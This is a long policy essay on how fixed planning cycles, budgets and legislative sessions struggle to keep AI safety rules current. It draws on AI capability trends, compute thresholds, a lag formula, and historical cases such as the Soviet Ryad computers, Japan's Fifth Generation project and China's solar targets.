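# Fixed planning cycles and fast-changing technology: how governments can keep AI safety rules current

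## Why governments plan in fixed cycles, and why AI strains them

Most governments set plans, budgets and legislative agendas for fixed periods, called planning cycles. They adopt economic plans for five years at a time and budgets for one to seven years, and they pass laws in sessions and terms whose dates are usually known long beforehand. AI safety rules, such as a duty on developers to test a powerful model before releasing it, are made in the same cycles as rules on pensions or railways. But AI models can gain major new abilities in the months between scheduled revisions. A mid-cycle shift is a change of this kind that comes after a government has fixed a plan, budget or law and before the next scheduled revision, and that undercuts the assumptions the government started from.

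### What the cycles fix

China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2021, covered 2021 to 2025. It had 20 headline targets. Eight were binding on officials, including an 18% cut in carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. The others were government expectations, such as growth of more than 7% a year in research and development spending. Ministries and provinces then wrote their own plans to match. This causes much of the rigidity, because anyone who revises a national target also has to reopen the plans based on it.

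The European Union's long-term budget, the multiannual financial framework, runs for seven years. The current one covers 2021 to 2027 and caps spending at about €1.07 trillion in 2018 prices, with a yearly ceiling for each broad heading. Annual budgets must stay under these ceilings, and raising a ceiling requires the agreement of every member state and the European Parliament's consent. The European Commission proposed its first draft in May 2018 and revised it in 2020, so some of the thinking behind spending in 2027 dates from nine years earlier.

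The Texas legislature, for example, meets in regular session for at most 140 days every second year, and any bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses. The last regular session ended on 2 June 2025 and the next opens on 12 January 2027. In the 19 months between them, the governor can call special sessions of up to 30 days and chooses their subjects. A member who noticed a gap in a new AI law in the summer of 2025 could do little except wait for the next regular session or persuade the governor to put the issue before a special one.

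### The case for fixed periods

Fixed planning cycles are slow, but one benefit is that they help ministries coordinate. Suppose a government wants to open a national laboratory for testing AI models in three years. The energy ministry must connect the power, the education ministry must pay for doctoral places, and the finance ministry must find money for computers. None of them will sensibly spend much unless it expects the others to do their part, and a shared plan with dates gives them reason to expect that.

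Fixed periods also help finance ministries to control spending. Each ministry gets the whole benefit of its own programme, while taxpayers at large bear the cost, so every ministry tends to ask for too much. Spending ceilings set before the requests arrive force a choice between programmes. This is a reason to fix the figures, and some evidence supports fixing them for more than one year. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), studied US federal agencies, which generally lose any money they have not committed by the end of the financial year. The agencies spent nearly five times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week during the rest of it, and the IT projects they bought in that last week got markedly lower quality ratings.

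Investors and companies want predictability. A firm that builds a data centre or hires a team to run safety tests recovers the cost over years, so it needs some idea of the rules that will apply during that time. The underlying principle is legal certainty, which means that people should be able to know what a rule requires of them before they act. EU courts treat it as a general principle of law. Legal certainty matters most to small firms, which cannot afford a legal department to track amendments.

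The last reason is commitment. In their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government free to change its policy at any time can end up worse off than one that has bound itself. Patents are one of their examples. Once something has been invented, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone use the invention. Inventors can foresee this, so without a binding promise they invent less. The same reasoning applies to policies whose costs come before an election and whose benefits come after it. Under the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, ministers must set each five-year limit on national emissions about 12 years before the period begins, so at least two general elections fall between the decision and most of its effects.

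Coordination and spending control are reasons to fix dates and totals, but not technical definitions, such as which models count as dangerous. Legal certainty is a reason to fix definitions, but it weakens when the technology changes and the text doesn't, because companies then have to guess how an old term applies to a new product. Companies can also plan around a rule that changes, as long as they know when it may change, who may change it and how much notice they will get. The argument from commitment is harder to answer, because any power to revise a safety rule can also be used to weaken it under pressure. Drafters who make a rule easy to update have to accept some of that risk.

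### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

In 2011, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, published the standard account of the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. He attributed the gap to much legislation assuming that the technology it covers will stay the same, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to correct that assumption. The EU's AI Act, for instance, took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force.

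American law on email privacy shows how a rule becomes outdated when it assumes technology will stay the same. In 1986 Congress required the police to get a warrant for messages that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but let them obtain older ones without one. This made some sense when storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail, because a message still on the provider's computer after six months looked abandoned. Twenty years later people kept their whole correspondence on providers' computers, and the unchanged law let the police obtain most of it without a warrant.

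David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say where it should go. By the time its harms are clear, industries, habits and investments depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the motor car, whose most serious problem, according to an early British royal commission, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

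People often confuse the pacing problem with Collingridge's dilemma, but the two need different solutions. A faster legislature would shrink the pacing problem but do much less about Collingridge's dilemma, because it would still not know early on what to legislate. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later, and continuing to look for signs of error after making them. A drafter who follows that advice puts less effort into predicting the technology and more into making the rule easy to revise.

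Some lawyers reply that the problem is overstated because law adapts without new legislation. A broad duty can cover machines that nobody foresaw when it was enacted. The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it applies to warehouse robots as well as lathes. Courts can also correct an outdated law. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a US federal appeals court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches protects email held by a provider, so the police need a warrant to obtain it regardless of the message's age.

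This reply has some force, and it is a reason to put a general duty into any AI safety law. But the email ruling came 24 years after the statute, and it required somebody with a grievance and the means to litigate. The defendant did not benefit from it, because the court allowed the emails as evidence on the ground that the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith. Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm. That may be tolerable for a warehouse accident, because the next employer learns from the last one's case. It works poorly for very large or irreversible harms, which are the main concern of AI safety rules. Somebody also has to decide what a developer should test for next month, which a general duty leaves open.

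### How fast AI is moving

How much this matters depends on how fast the technology changes. Two series of tests from 2026, each run by a single body, give a fair idea of the pace.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its test in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. At the end of July, OpenAI was still trying to understand why its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scores tripled when the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra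 on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%.

That last score also came from the adapted setup. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize explains that the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score as 70.3%, behind 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The fairer measure of progress is therefore the rise from under 1% to between 70% and 81% in about eight months. The 100% shows what a determined user can get out of the model. A legislator who wrote a score on such a test into law would also have to specify the setup, or the figure would mean very little. The foundation is already working on a successor test, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

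Hacking is closer than puzzle games to what a safety law would regulate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can break into them without human help. One of these, called The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and AISI wrote that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A later version of the same model completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second network that no model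 had solved before.

The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and it had no planted weaknesses for a model to find, unlike the earlier networks. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into it in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168 in model usage, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

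The result is limited because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, and Zero Energy, too, had no active defenders. Still, a security rule drafted in April on the assumption that AI could threaten only small, neglected networks would have been based on a false premise by the end of the year. Even the institute, whose job is to keep up with these models, spent five months on a test that they passed at the first attempt.

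Its forecasts have also quickly become outdated. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that pace too. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* estimates that, at a similar rate of one doubling every four months, the best models at the time of the 2028 US presidential election would be about 250 times as capable as those of 2026. Growth could slow, and a model that handles much longer tasks is not dangerous in the same proportion. But the two advances measured in 2026 each took about eight months, which is less than a seventh of a five-year plan, and each fell entirely between two regular sessions of the Texas legislature.

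Complaints that governments are falling behind have become common. The *New York Times* published an investigation on the subject on 27 September 2026. In South Africa, Rosman (2026), in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, urged the government to stress-test its economic policies against rapid automation and to build its own capacity to evaluate models. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, criticised Washington, where the government's AI testing centre has changed its name twice and still sits inside the Commerce Department. Both are opinion pieces, so they are better evidence of the mood than of the size of the gap. Kornbluh's complaint is also as much about political will as about timing, since a faster process would not make an unwilling administration regulate.

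Governments that want to change course within a fixed cycle have three main ways to do it. A mid-term review is a scheduled assessment of a plan, budget or law, held early enough for the government to correct it before its term ends. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Delegated rulemaking lets an executive body make binding rules under a power the legislature has given it, so it can update the details without a new statute.

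## Measuring how quickly a rule goes out of date

Before choosing a remedy, a drafter needs to estimate roughly how old the evidence behind a rule will be when an authority applies it. The drafter can usually find the two numbers needed in a timetable, and can use the estimate to compare a five-year plan with a yearly revision.

### Noticing, deciding and implementing

The lag is the time between the date of the evidence a rule rests on and the day the rule takes effect. Its three parts are noticing, deciding and implementing. Noticing lasts until officials have learned of a change in the technology and accepted that it is real. Deciding covers the drafting, consultation, negotiation and voting that follow, and ends when the government adopts a text. Implementing lasts from then until the text binds anyone. During that time, regulators write guidance and hire staff, and companies prepare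 to comply.

In December 2023, negotiators of the EU's AI Act agreed on extra duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models, which they identified by a compute threshold, a set number of calculations used in training. The European Commission said then that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4, released nine months earlier, and probably Google's Gemini. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the duties did not begin to apply until August 2025, when GPT-4, the rule's main piece of evidence, was almost two and a half years old.

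Even specialists can be slow to notice what new AI models can do, because somebody has to test each one. METR, a non-profit, runs the best-known series of measurements of AI capabilities. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases for lack of capacity. It added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and that was still the latest model in the series in October, when *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed the data. A ministry relying on the series that month would have started drafting its rules with a figure about five months old.

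### The age of the evidence

Call the lag L and the review interval T, both in years. On the day a rule takes effect, its evidence is L years old. After a further t years it is L + t years old, and when a revised rule replaces it at the end of the interval, it is L + T years old. The age rises in a straight line between those two values, so the average lies halfway:

average age = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (L + t) dt = L + T/2

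If a rule in a five-year plan takes a year and a half to prepare, L = 1.5 and T = 5. Its evidence is between 1.5 and 6.5 years old while the rule is in force, and 4 years old on average. A rule that an agency revises every year after six months' preparation has L = 0.5 and T = 1. Its evidence is between 0.5 and 1.5 years old, and 1 year old on average. At its oldest, this evidence is the same age as the five-year rule's evidence on the day that rule takes effect.

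Cutting the lag by a month lowers the average age of the evidence by a month, twice as much as cutting the review interval by a month. But in a five-year plan, the interval accounts for most of the average age because it is so long. If the planners in the first case could prepare the rule instantly, its evidence would still be 2.5 years old on average. If they kept their slow preparation but revised the rule every year, the average would fall by half to 2 years, which is double that of the agency with the six-month lag.

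The formula assumes that each revision happens on time and rests on new evidence. A review that examines new evidence and leaves the rule unchanged also counts as a revision. Missing a review doubles the interval, which in the five-year case would raise the average from 4 years to 6.5.

### From years to capability

Four years is a long time in AI. To estimate how much capability has changed since a rule was written, a drafter needs a measure that covers several years, and METR's is the most widely used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task several times. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer,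 so METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is the human task length at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025 METR found that the longest horizon among the available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(A/D) over A months. At that rate, the horizon doubles about 6.9 times (48/7) in four years and becomes 116 times as long. In one year it doubles about 1.7 times and becomes 3.3 times as long.

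Growth has been faster in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks where the first version had 170, puts the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and at 89 days for those since 2024. The first of these is close to the 4.7 months that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for hacking tasks in February. The newer rates change the results a great deal:

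| | Five-year plan | Yearly revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Review interval | 5 years | 1 year |
| Average age of evidence | 4 years | 1 year |
| Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | 116-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Growth, doubling every 131 days | about 2,300-fold | about 7-fold |
| Growth, doubling every 89 days | about 90,000-fold | about 17-fold |

The figure at the bottom of the middle column is too uncertain to use as a forecast, because a small error in the doubling time compounds over four years. If the true doubling time were up to 10% longer or shorter than 131 days, growth could range from about 1,100-fold to 5,500-fold over four years, but only from about 6-fold to 9-fold over one year. This uncertainty is an argument against long review intervals, separate from the fact that they leave rules more out of date. The drafters of a rule on a five-year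 cycle cannot estimate how out of date it will become.

The estimated doubling time seems to depend more on the choice of tasks, which METR selected to cover technical work, than on the statistics. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis on METR's tasks without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. When METR changed the tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is enough to turn a 460-fold change over four years into the 2,300-fold one.

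Past data offer a check without extrapolation. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, or one doubling about every five months. If an authority had applied a rule based on GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the rule would have been out of date by a factor of 91, even though its evidence would have been 32 months old, more than a year less than the average in the five-year case.

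A 91-fold longer horizon does not make a model 91 times as capable. Nguyen and Fithian, who re-estimated the horizons of 26 models, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential trend itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no existing measure has units of equal size, so there is no firm basis for calling leaps in AI big or small. If Lewis is right, legislators can still use the growth factors to rank timetables, since a longer wait means more change on any measure that keeps rising, but not to judge how much more dangerous a model has become.

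The measurements also go out of date. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The model had solved so many of the tasks that the estimate ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but for half a year the best available measure had been of little use for the models that a safety rule would most concern.

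The rate isn't fixed either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The possibility still matters to people drafting rules, because doubling the pace squares the growth factor. If the earlier doubling time was seven months, twice the pace would raise a year's growth from 3.3-fold to almost 11-fold.

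### Why a compute threshold ages in two directions

Some laws use the size of a model's training run as a substitute for measuring its capability. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that computers do during training. A developer can work out this number before training starts, and nobody can argue about which test to use. But the threshold goes wrong in two ways at once.

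Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020 for the most advanced language models. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. An earlier estimate of 4.5-fold a year gives a similar figure of 18 months. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, 14 months after the negotiators settled on 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 46 times the legal threshold.

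A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute covered one or two leading models in 2023 and now covers dozens. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above it, and another 22 that it thinks are below it but might not be. The newest models in that list date from about the middle of 2025, so today's total is almost certainly higher. Some of the 33, such as an in-house model of the Saudi oil company Aramco, were never close to the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would only delay the problem. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

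These projections could prove too high. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply because they have been taking a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth in the largest training runs slowed to that pace, they would take two and a half years to grow tenfold, and a threshold would last longer, though still for only half of a five-year plan.

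As developers find more efficient ways to train, models well below the compute threshold gain abilities that once required crossing it. Epoch AI's current dashboard gives no rate for this. The usual figure, about threefold a year, comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months. At threefold a year, a developer can match a model after three years with a twenty-seventh of the compute. But halving times from 5 to 14 months fit the paper's data, so the reduction after three years could be anywhere from 6-fold to almost 150-fold.

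GPT-4 shows how quickly efficiency gains can undermine a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold each year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 while staying below the threshold within about eight months. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which outscored the original GPT-4 on common tests. V3's published size and training data imply that training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total and about a third of the EU's threshold.

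No single change to the threshold can correct both errors. A legislator would have to raise it fivefold each year to cover only frontier models, the most capable at a given time, but cut it by two-thirds each year to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, the two thresholds would be about 1.3 × 10²⁷ and 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, more than 3,000 times apart. Disputes over updating a threshold, like the one in the EU, are therefore partly about the rule's purpose. Drafters should write that purpose into the law so that whoever updates the threshold later can tell whether to raise or lower it.

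Supervisors also need a reliable figure for a model's training compute to compare with the threshold. Many developers don't publish this figure, so Epoch AI estimates it from test scores where possible. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put many models on the wrong side of the threshold. Governments that use a threshold therefore need to require developers to report their own figures.

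### What the measures leave out

AI is improving faster at some tasks than at others, and METR's series tracks one of the faster areas. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming and mathematics, but less easily on tasks where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. METR's November update included some of these harder-to-mark tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

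Work inside companies also differs from a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. METR has said that its tasks are tidier than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but from very different starting points. Its doubling time therefore suits a rule about hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked. For a rule about AI systems that advise on welfare claims, using the same doubling time would probably overstate how fast the evidence goes out of date.

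A model can also improve after training, as when OpenAI tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores. METR has measured smaller effects, with OpenAI's o3 reaching a horizon of 94 minutes in one software framework and 78 in another on identical tasks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get part of their ability from computation at the time of use. None of this adds to training compute, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't account for these gains. A test result used in a safety rule can therefore go out of date even if the developer never retrains the model, because users have given it better tools or more time.

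The group of developers whose models have a given ability can also change. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by 6 to 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A drafter may reasonably impose a duty on just three or four large companies because only their models can break into a network. If the rule takes a year and a half to prepare, as in the five-year case, models with the same ability may have been free to download for most of a year before the duty begins.

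Many provisions don't depend on capability. A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, protection for employees who disclose a danger, and a requirement to keep test records for ten years would make as much sense for a model with a five-minute horizon as for one with a five-week horizon. Such provisions can still become outdated, for example when developers move their work to companies that the definitions don't cover, but doubling times can't predict how soon. The arithmetic applies to the parts of a law that name an ability, a test, a type of model or a number. Drafters often put both kinds of provision in the same article. If they separate them, the legislature can leave the reporting duty alone for a decade while an agency revises the list of tests every year.

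## Five-year plans: what happened when the technology changed mid-plan

Planners in the Soviet Union, Japan and China have each based five- or ten-year plans on assumptions about a technology that then changed. This section compares four cases: a Soviet computer family, a Japanese AI project, a Chinese solar power target, and the Chinese plan in force when ChatGPT appeared. The comparison covers what the planners assumed, what changed, when they noticed, what they could still alter, and what losses the mismatch caused.

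### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers, from small to very large, that all ran the same programs. Soviet factories were then making several incompatible designs, with little software for any of them. The Soviet economic plan for 1966 therefore included a project to design a compatible family, which became known as Ryad ("row"). V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, describes what followed in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*.

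In January 1967 a commission concluded that the new machines should reproduce a foreign design exactly, so that they could run foreign software. Levin's team finished its pilot design that summer. Officials then took more than two years to decide which foreign design to copy. They considered buying licences from ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany, but the government did not provide the foreign currency in time. At the end of 1969 they chose IBM, partly because its documentation was far more complete (some of the manuals were on sale in Soviet bookshops) and partly because further delay would have held up the factories.

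The date of the decision to copy IBM's System/360 is somewhat uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked a decision to copy the IBM machines about ten years earlier. Levin's account of rival proposals in the late 1960s suggests that the official was describing a preference that nobody yet had the authority to impose on the ministries and factories. Either way, the choice rested on the assumption that System/360 would stay close to the state of the art long enough to justify the effort of copying it. IBM announced its successor, System/370, in June 1970, about six months after the final decision.

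Soviet engineers noticed IBM's new computers quickly but were slow to build their own versions. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the Soviet Union and its allies used almost every means they had to collect information on both the IBM 360 and 370 families. The first Ryad computers went into production in 1972, at least seven years after the first 360s. Prototypes with the features of the 370 followed in 1976, at least five years after the 370s went on the market. The CIA put the general gap with the West in the mid-1970s at about seven years and predicted that it would widen. It expected Soviet-bloc users in the late 1980s to be working on machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

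The planners could improve individual models. In 1974–75, for example, designers of the ES-1033 adopted an internal layout that Western makers of similar machines had begun using only a couple of years before. But the planners could hardly abandon the IBM design, because all the software they had copied depended on it. Luckily for them, IBM kept the 370 compatible with the 360, so the older programs remained useful.

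They fared worse with changes that came from outside IBM's large machines. Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that networks combining small computers with large ones proved more sensible than the cumbersome systems built on the IBM pattern. The institute in charge of Ryad showed no interest in these networks because they did not fit its programme of adapting IBM software. Ryad computers that many people could use interactively from their own screens became common only in 1985–87, just as personal computers arrived.

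The bet also reduced the allies' independence. An earlier CIA report, written while engineers were still testing the first prototypes, described how Moscow had persuaded five East European governments to play down their own computer plans. The Soviet Union was apparently counting on 3,000 to 5,000 machines, but its factories could make the special circuits for the two largest models only experimentally.

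Levin defends the decision, which was partly his own, by pointing out that nobody in the Soviet Union was then seriously trying to write original operating systems or other basic software. Copying a proven design was probably a reasonable way to catch up. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey by outsiders, called the resulting family of computers backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable technological and economic importance. The problem was that the planners had made every later machine depend on a choice based on evidence from 1964.

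### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to avoid that trap by aiming ahead of everyone else. In 1982 it began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. Over three years and more than a hundred meetings, a committee had chosen logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them, and parallel machines, which divide a job among many processors. The target was a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences, or steps of derivation, per second.

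Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a professor at Keio University, of how the ministry divided the time and money:

| Stage | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years, from 1982 | Basic technologies | about ¥8 billion |
| 4 years, to fiscal 1988 | Small and medium subsystems | about ¥22 billion |
| 3 years, 1989–91 | Complete prototype | about ¥21 billion |
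| 1 added year, 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | about ¥3.6 billion |

The total was about ¥54 billion, which Ishikawa (1993) converts to $417 million in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

This arrangement was more flexible than most five-year plans. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which ran the research, explains in its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* that it would plan each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and that the budget would depend on what the researchers had achieved. MITI also had to negotiate the money with the finance ministry every year. The researchers started with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, but used this freedom to design a replacement, KL1, when they found that Prolog was badly suited to running many processes at once.

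The stage plans gave planners a regular occasion to ask whether the project was getting closer to its 1981 goals, but nobody used it to reconsider logic programming itself or the decision to build special machines for it. Whether anyone outside the project would still want the result was a separate question, because a project can move closer to its goals while demand for the result falls every year.

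Furukawa notes that the capacity of a single chip was quadrupling every three years, or growing about 100-fold in a decade. Designers of specialised machines benefited too, but they needed years to turn new chips into a working computer. Bibel (1992) observed in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that by the time a specialised machine was ready, general-purpose machines had often improved enough to cancel its advantage. Tick (1992) wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers regarded the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the project's main failure.

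The project nevertheless met the lower end of its speed target. ICOT described its computers as the most powerful in the world for processing symbols, with about 1,000 processors in total. These were spread across several machines; the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists one with 512 processors and another with 256. By then few people outside the project wanted such a machine. When MITI offered the software free to anyone in 1992, most of it ran properly only on the project's own hardware. A two-year follow-on project from 1993 set out to move it to ordinary Unix computers, the first large correction for changes in the market.

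Bibel judged the project "an outstanding success" scientifically but put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". Uchida and Fuchi, who helped to run the project, explain in their *Preface* to the evaluation papers that ICOT held the evaluation workshop itself and asked overseas researchers who had collaborated with it for their opinions. Bibel admitted that readers might consider him biased. But his finding of almost no economic effect is more credible coming from an insider, and it agrees with a *New York Times* article of June 1992, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The article concluded that the industry had moved away from a path that had seemed wise ten years earlier.

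The two sides disagree most clearly about persistence. Bibel saw the long commitment to the same goals as one of the strengths of the Japanese approach, while the newspaper thought it had become a liability. For basic research, Bibel has a good case, since most of the benefit lay in papers and trained people. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, thought the project's real success was a generation of engineers who had learned to work across company lines. A safety rule has no comparable by-product, so the public gets little if a ministry spends ten years perfecting a test for a kind of AI that developers have abandoned.

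### China's solar target

Solar technology improved faster than China's planners had expected, and they quickly raised their target. At the end of 2010 the country had about 1 gigawatt (GW) of solar capacity, and officials intended to have 5 GW by 2015. According to RenewEconomy's *Solar Insights*, they raised the goal four times within 15 months, to 10, 15, 21 and finally 35 GW. The State Council, China's cabinet, made the last figure official in July 2013.

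The main technical change was a fall in the price of equipment, which made solar power more attractive, according to the trade publication Recharge. Recharge also noted that officials were still raising the target well into the 2011–15 period, even though the renewable-energy plan for those years had not yet been published. The early increases were easy because few other plans depended on a figure in an unpublished plan. Only the last increase, from 21 to 35 GW, changed a published figure, in the plan the energy administration had issued in 2012.

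Policy also favored a higher target. Reuters linked the increase to 15 GW to a surge of building after July 2011, when the government introduced a uniform national price for solar electricity. By 2013 the planners also had a struggling industry to rescue, and a larger domestic target gave its factories somewhere to sell. In its *Several Opinions of the State Council on Promoting the Healthy Development of Photovoltaic Industry* (2013), the State Council complained of serious overcapacity, trade barriers abroad and too much dependence on foreign buyers. UPI's report on the new target (2013) also mentioned a glut and American investigations into Chinese panels.

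The planners could raise the target easily because little else in the plan had to change with it, but turning it into useful electricity was harder. The State Council document set a 20-year subsidy period, funded by a surcharge on electricity bills, so every extra gigawatt created a long obligation. It also told officials to lower solar rates as costs fell, a sensible way to keep a subsidy in step with a technology. China finished 2015 with about 43 GW, well above the target. But the grid had not kept up, and in the western province of Gansu almost a third of the solar power that plants could have produced that year went to waste.

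Planners went on underestimating solar power long afterwards. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace lists solar additions of 55, 88, 216, 278 and 315 GW in the five years of the 14th plan, and says the outcome far exceeded what the plan had foreseen. This did little harm, because a solar target is a minimum that builders may exceed. But a limit in a safety rule, such as a compute threshold, has to be revised when smaller models become dangerous.

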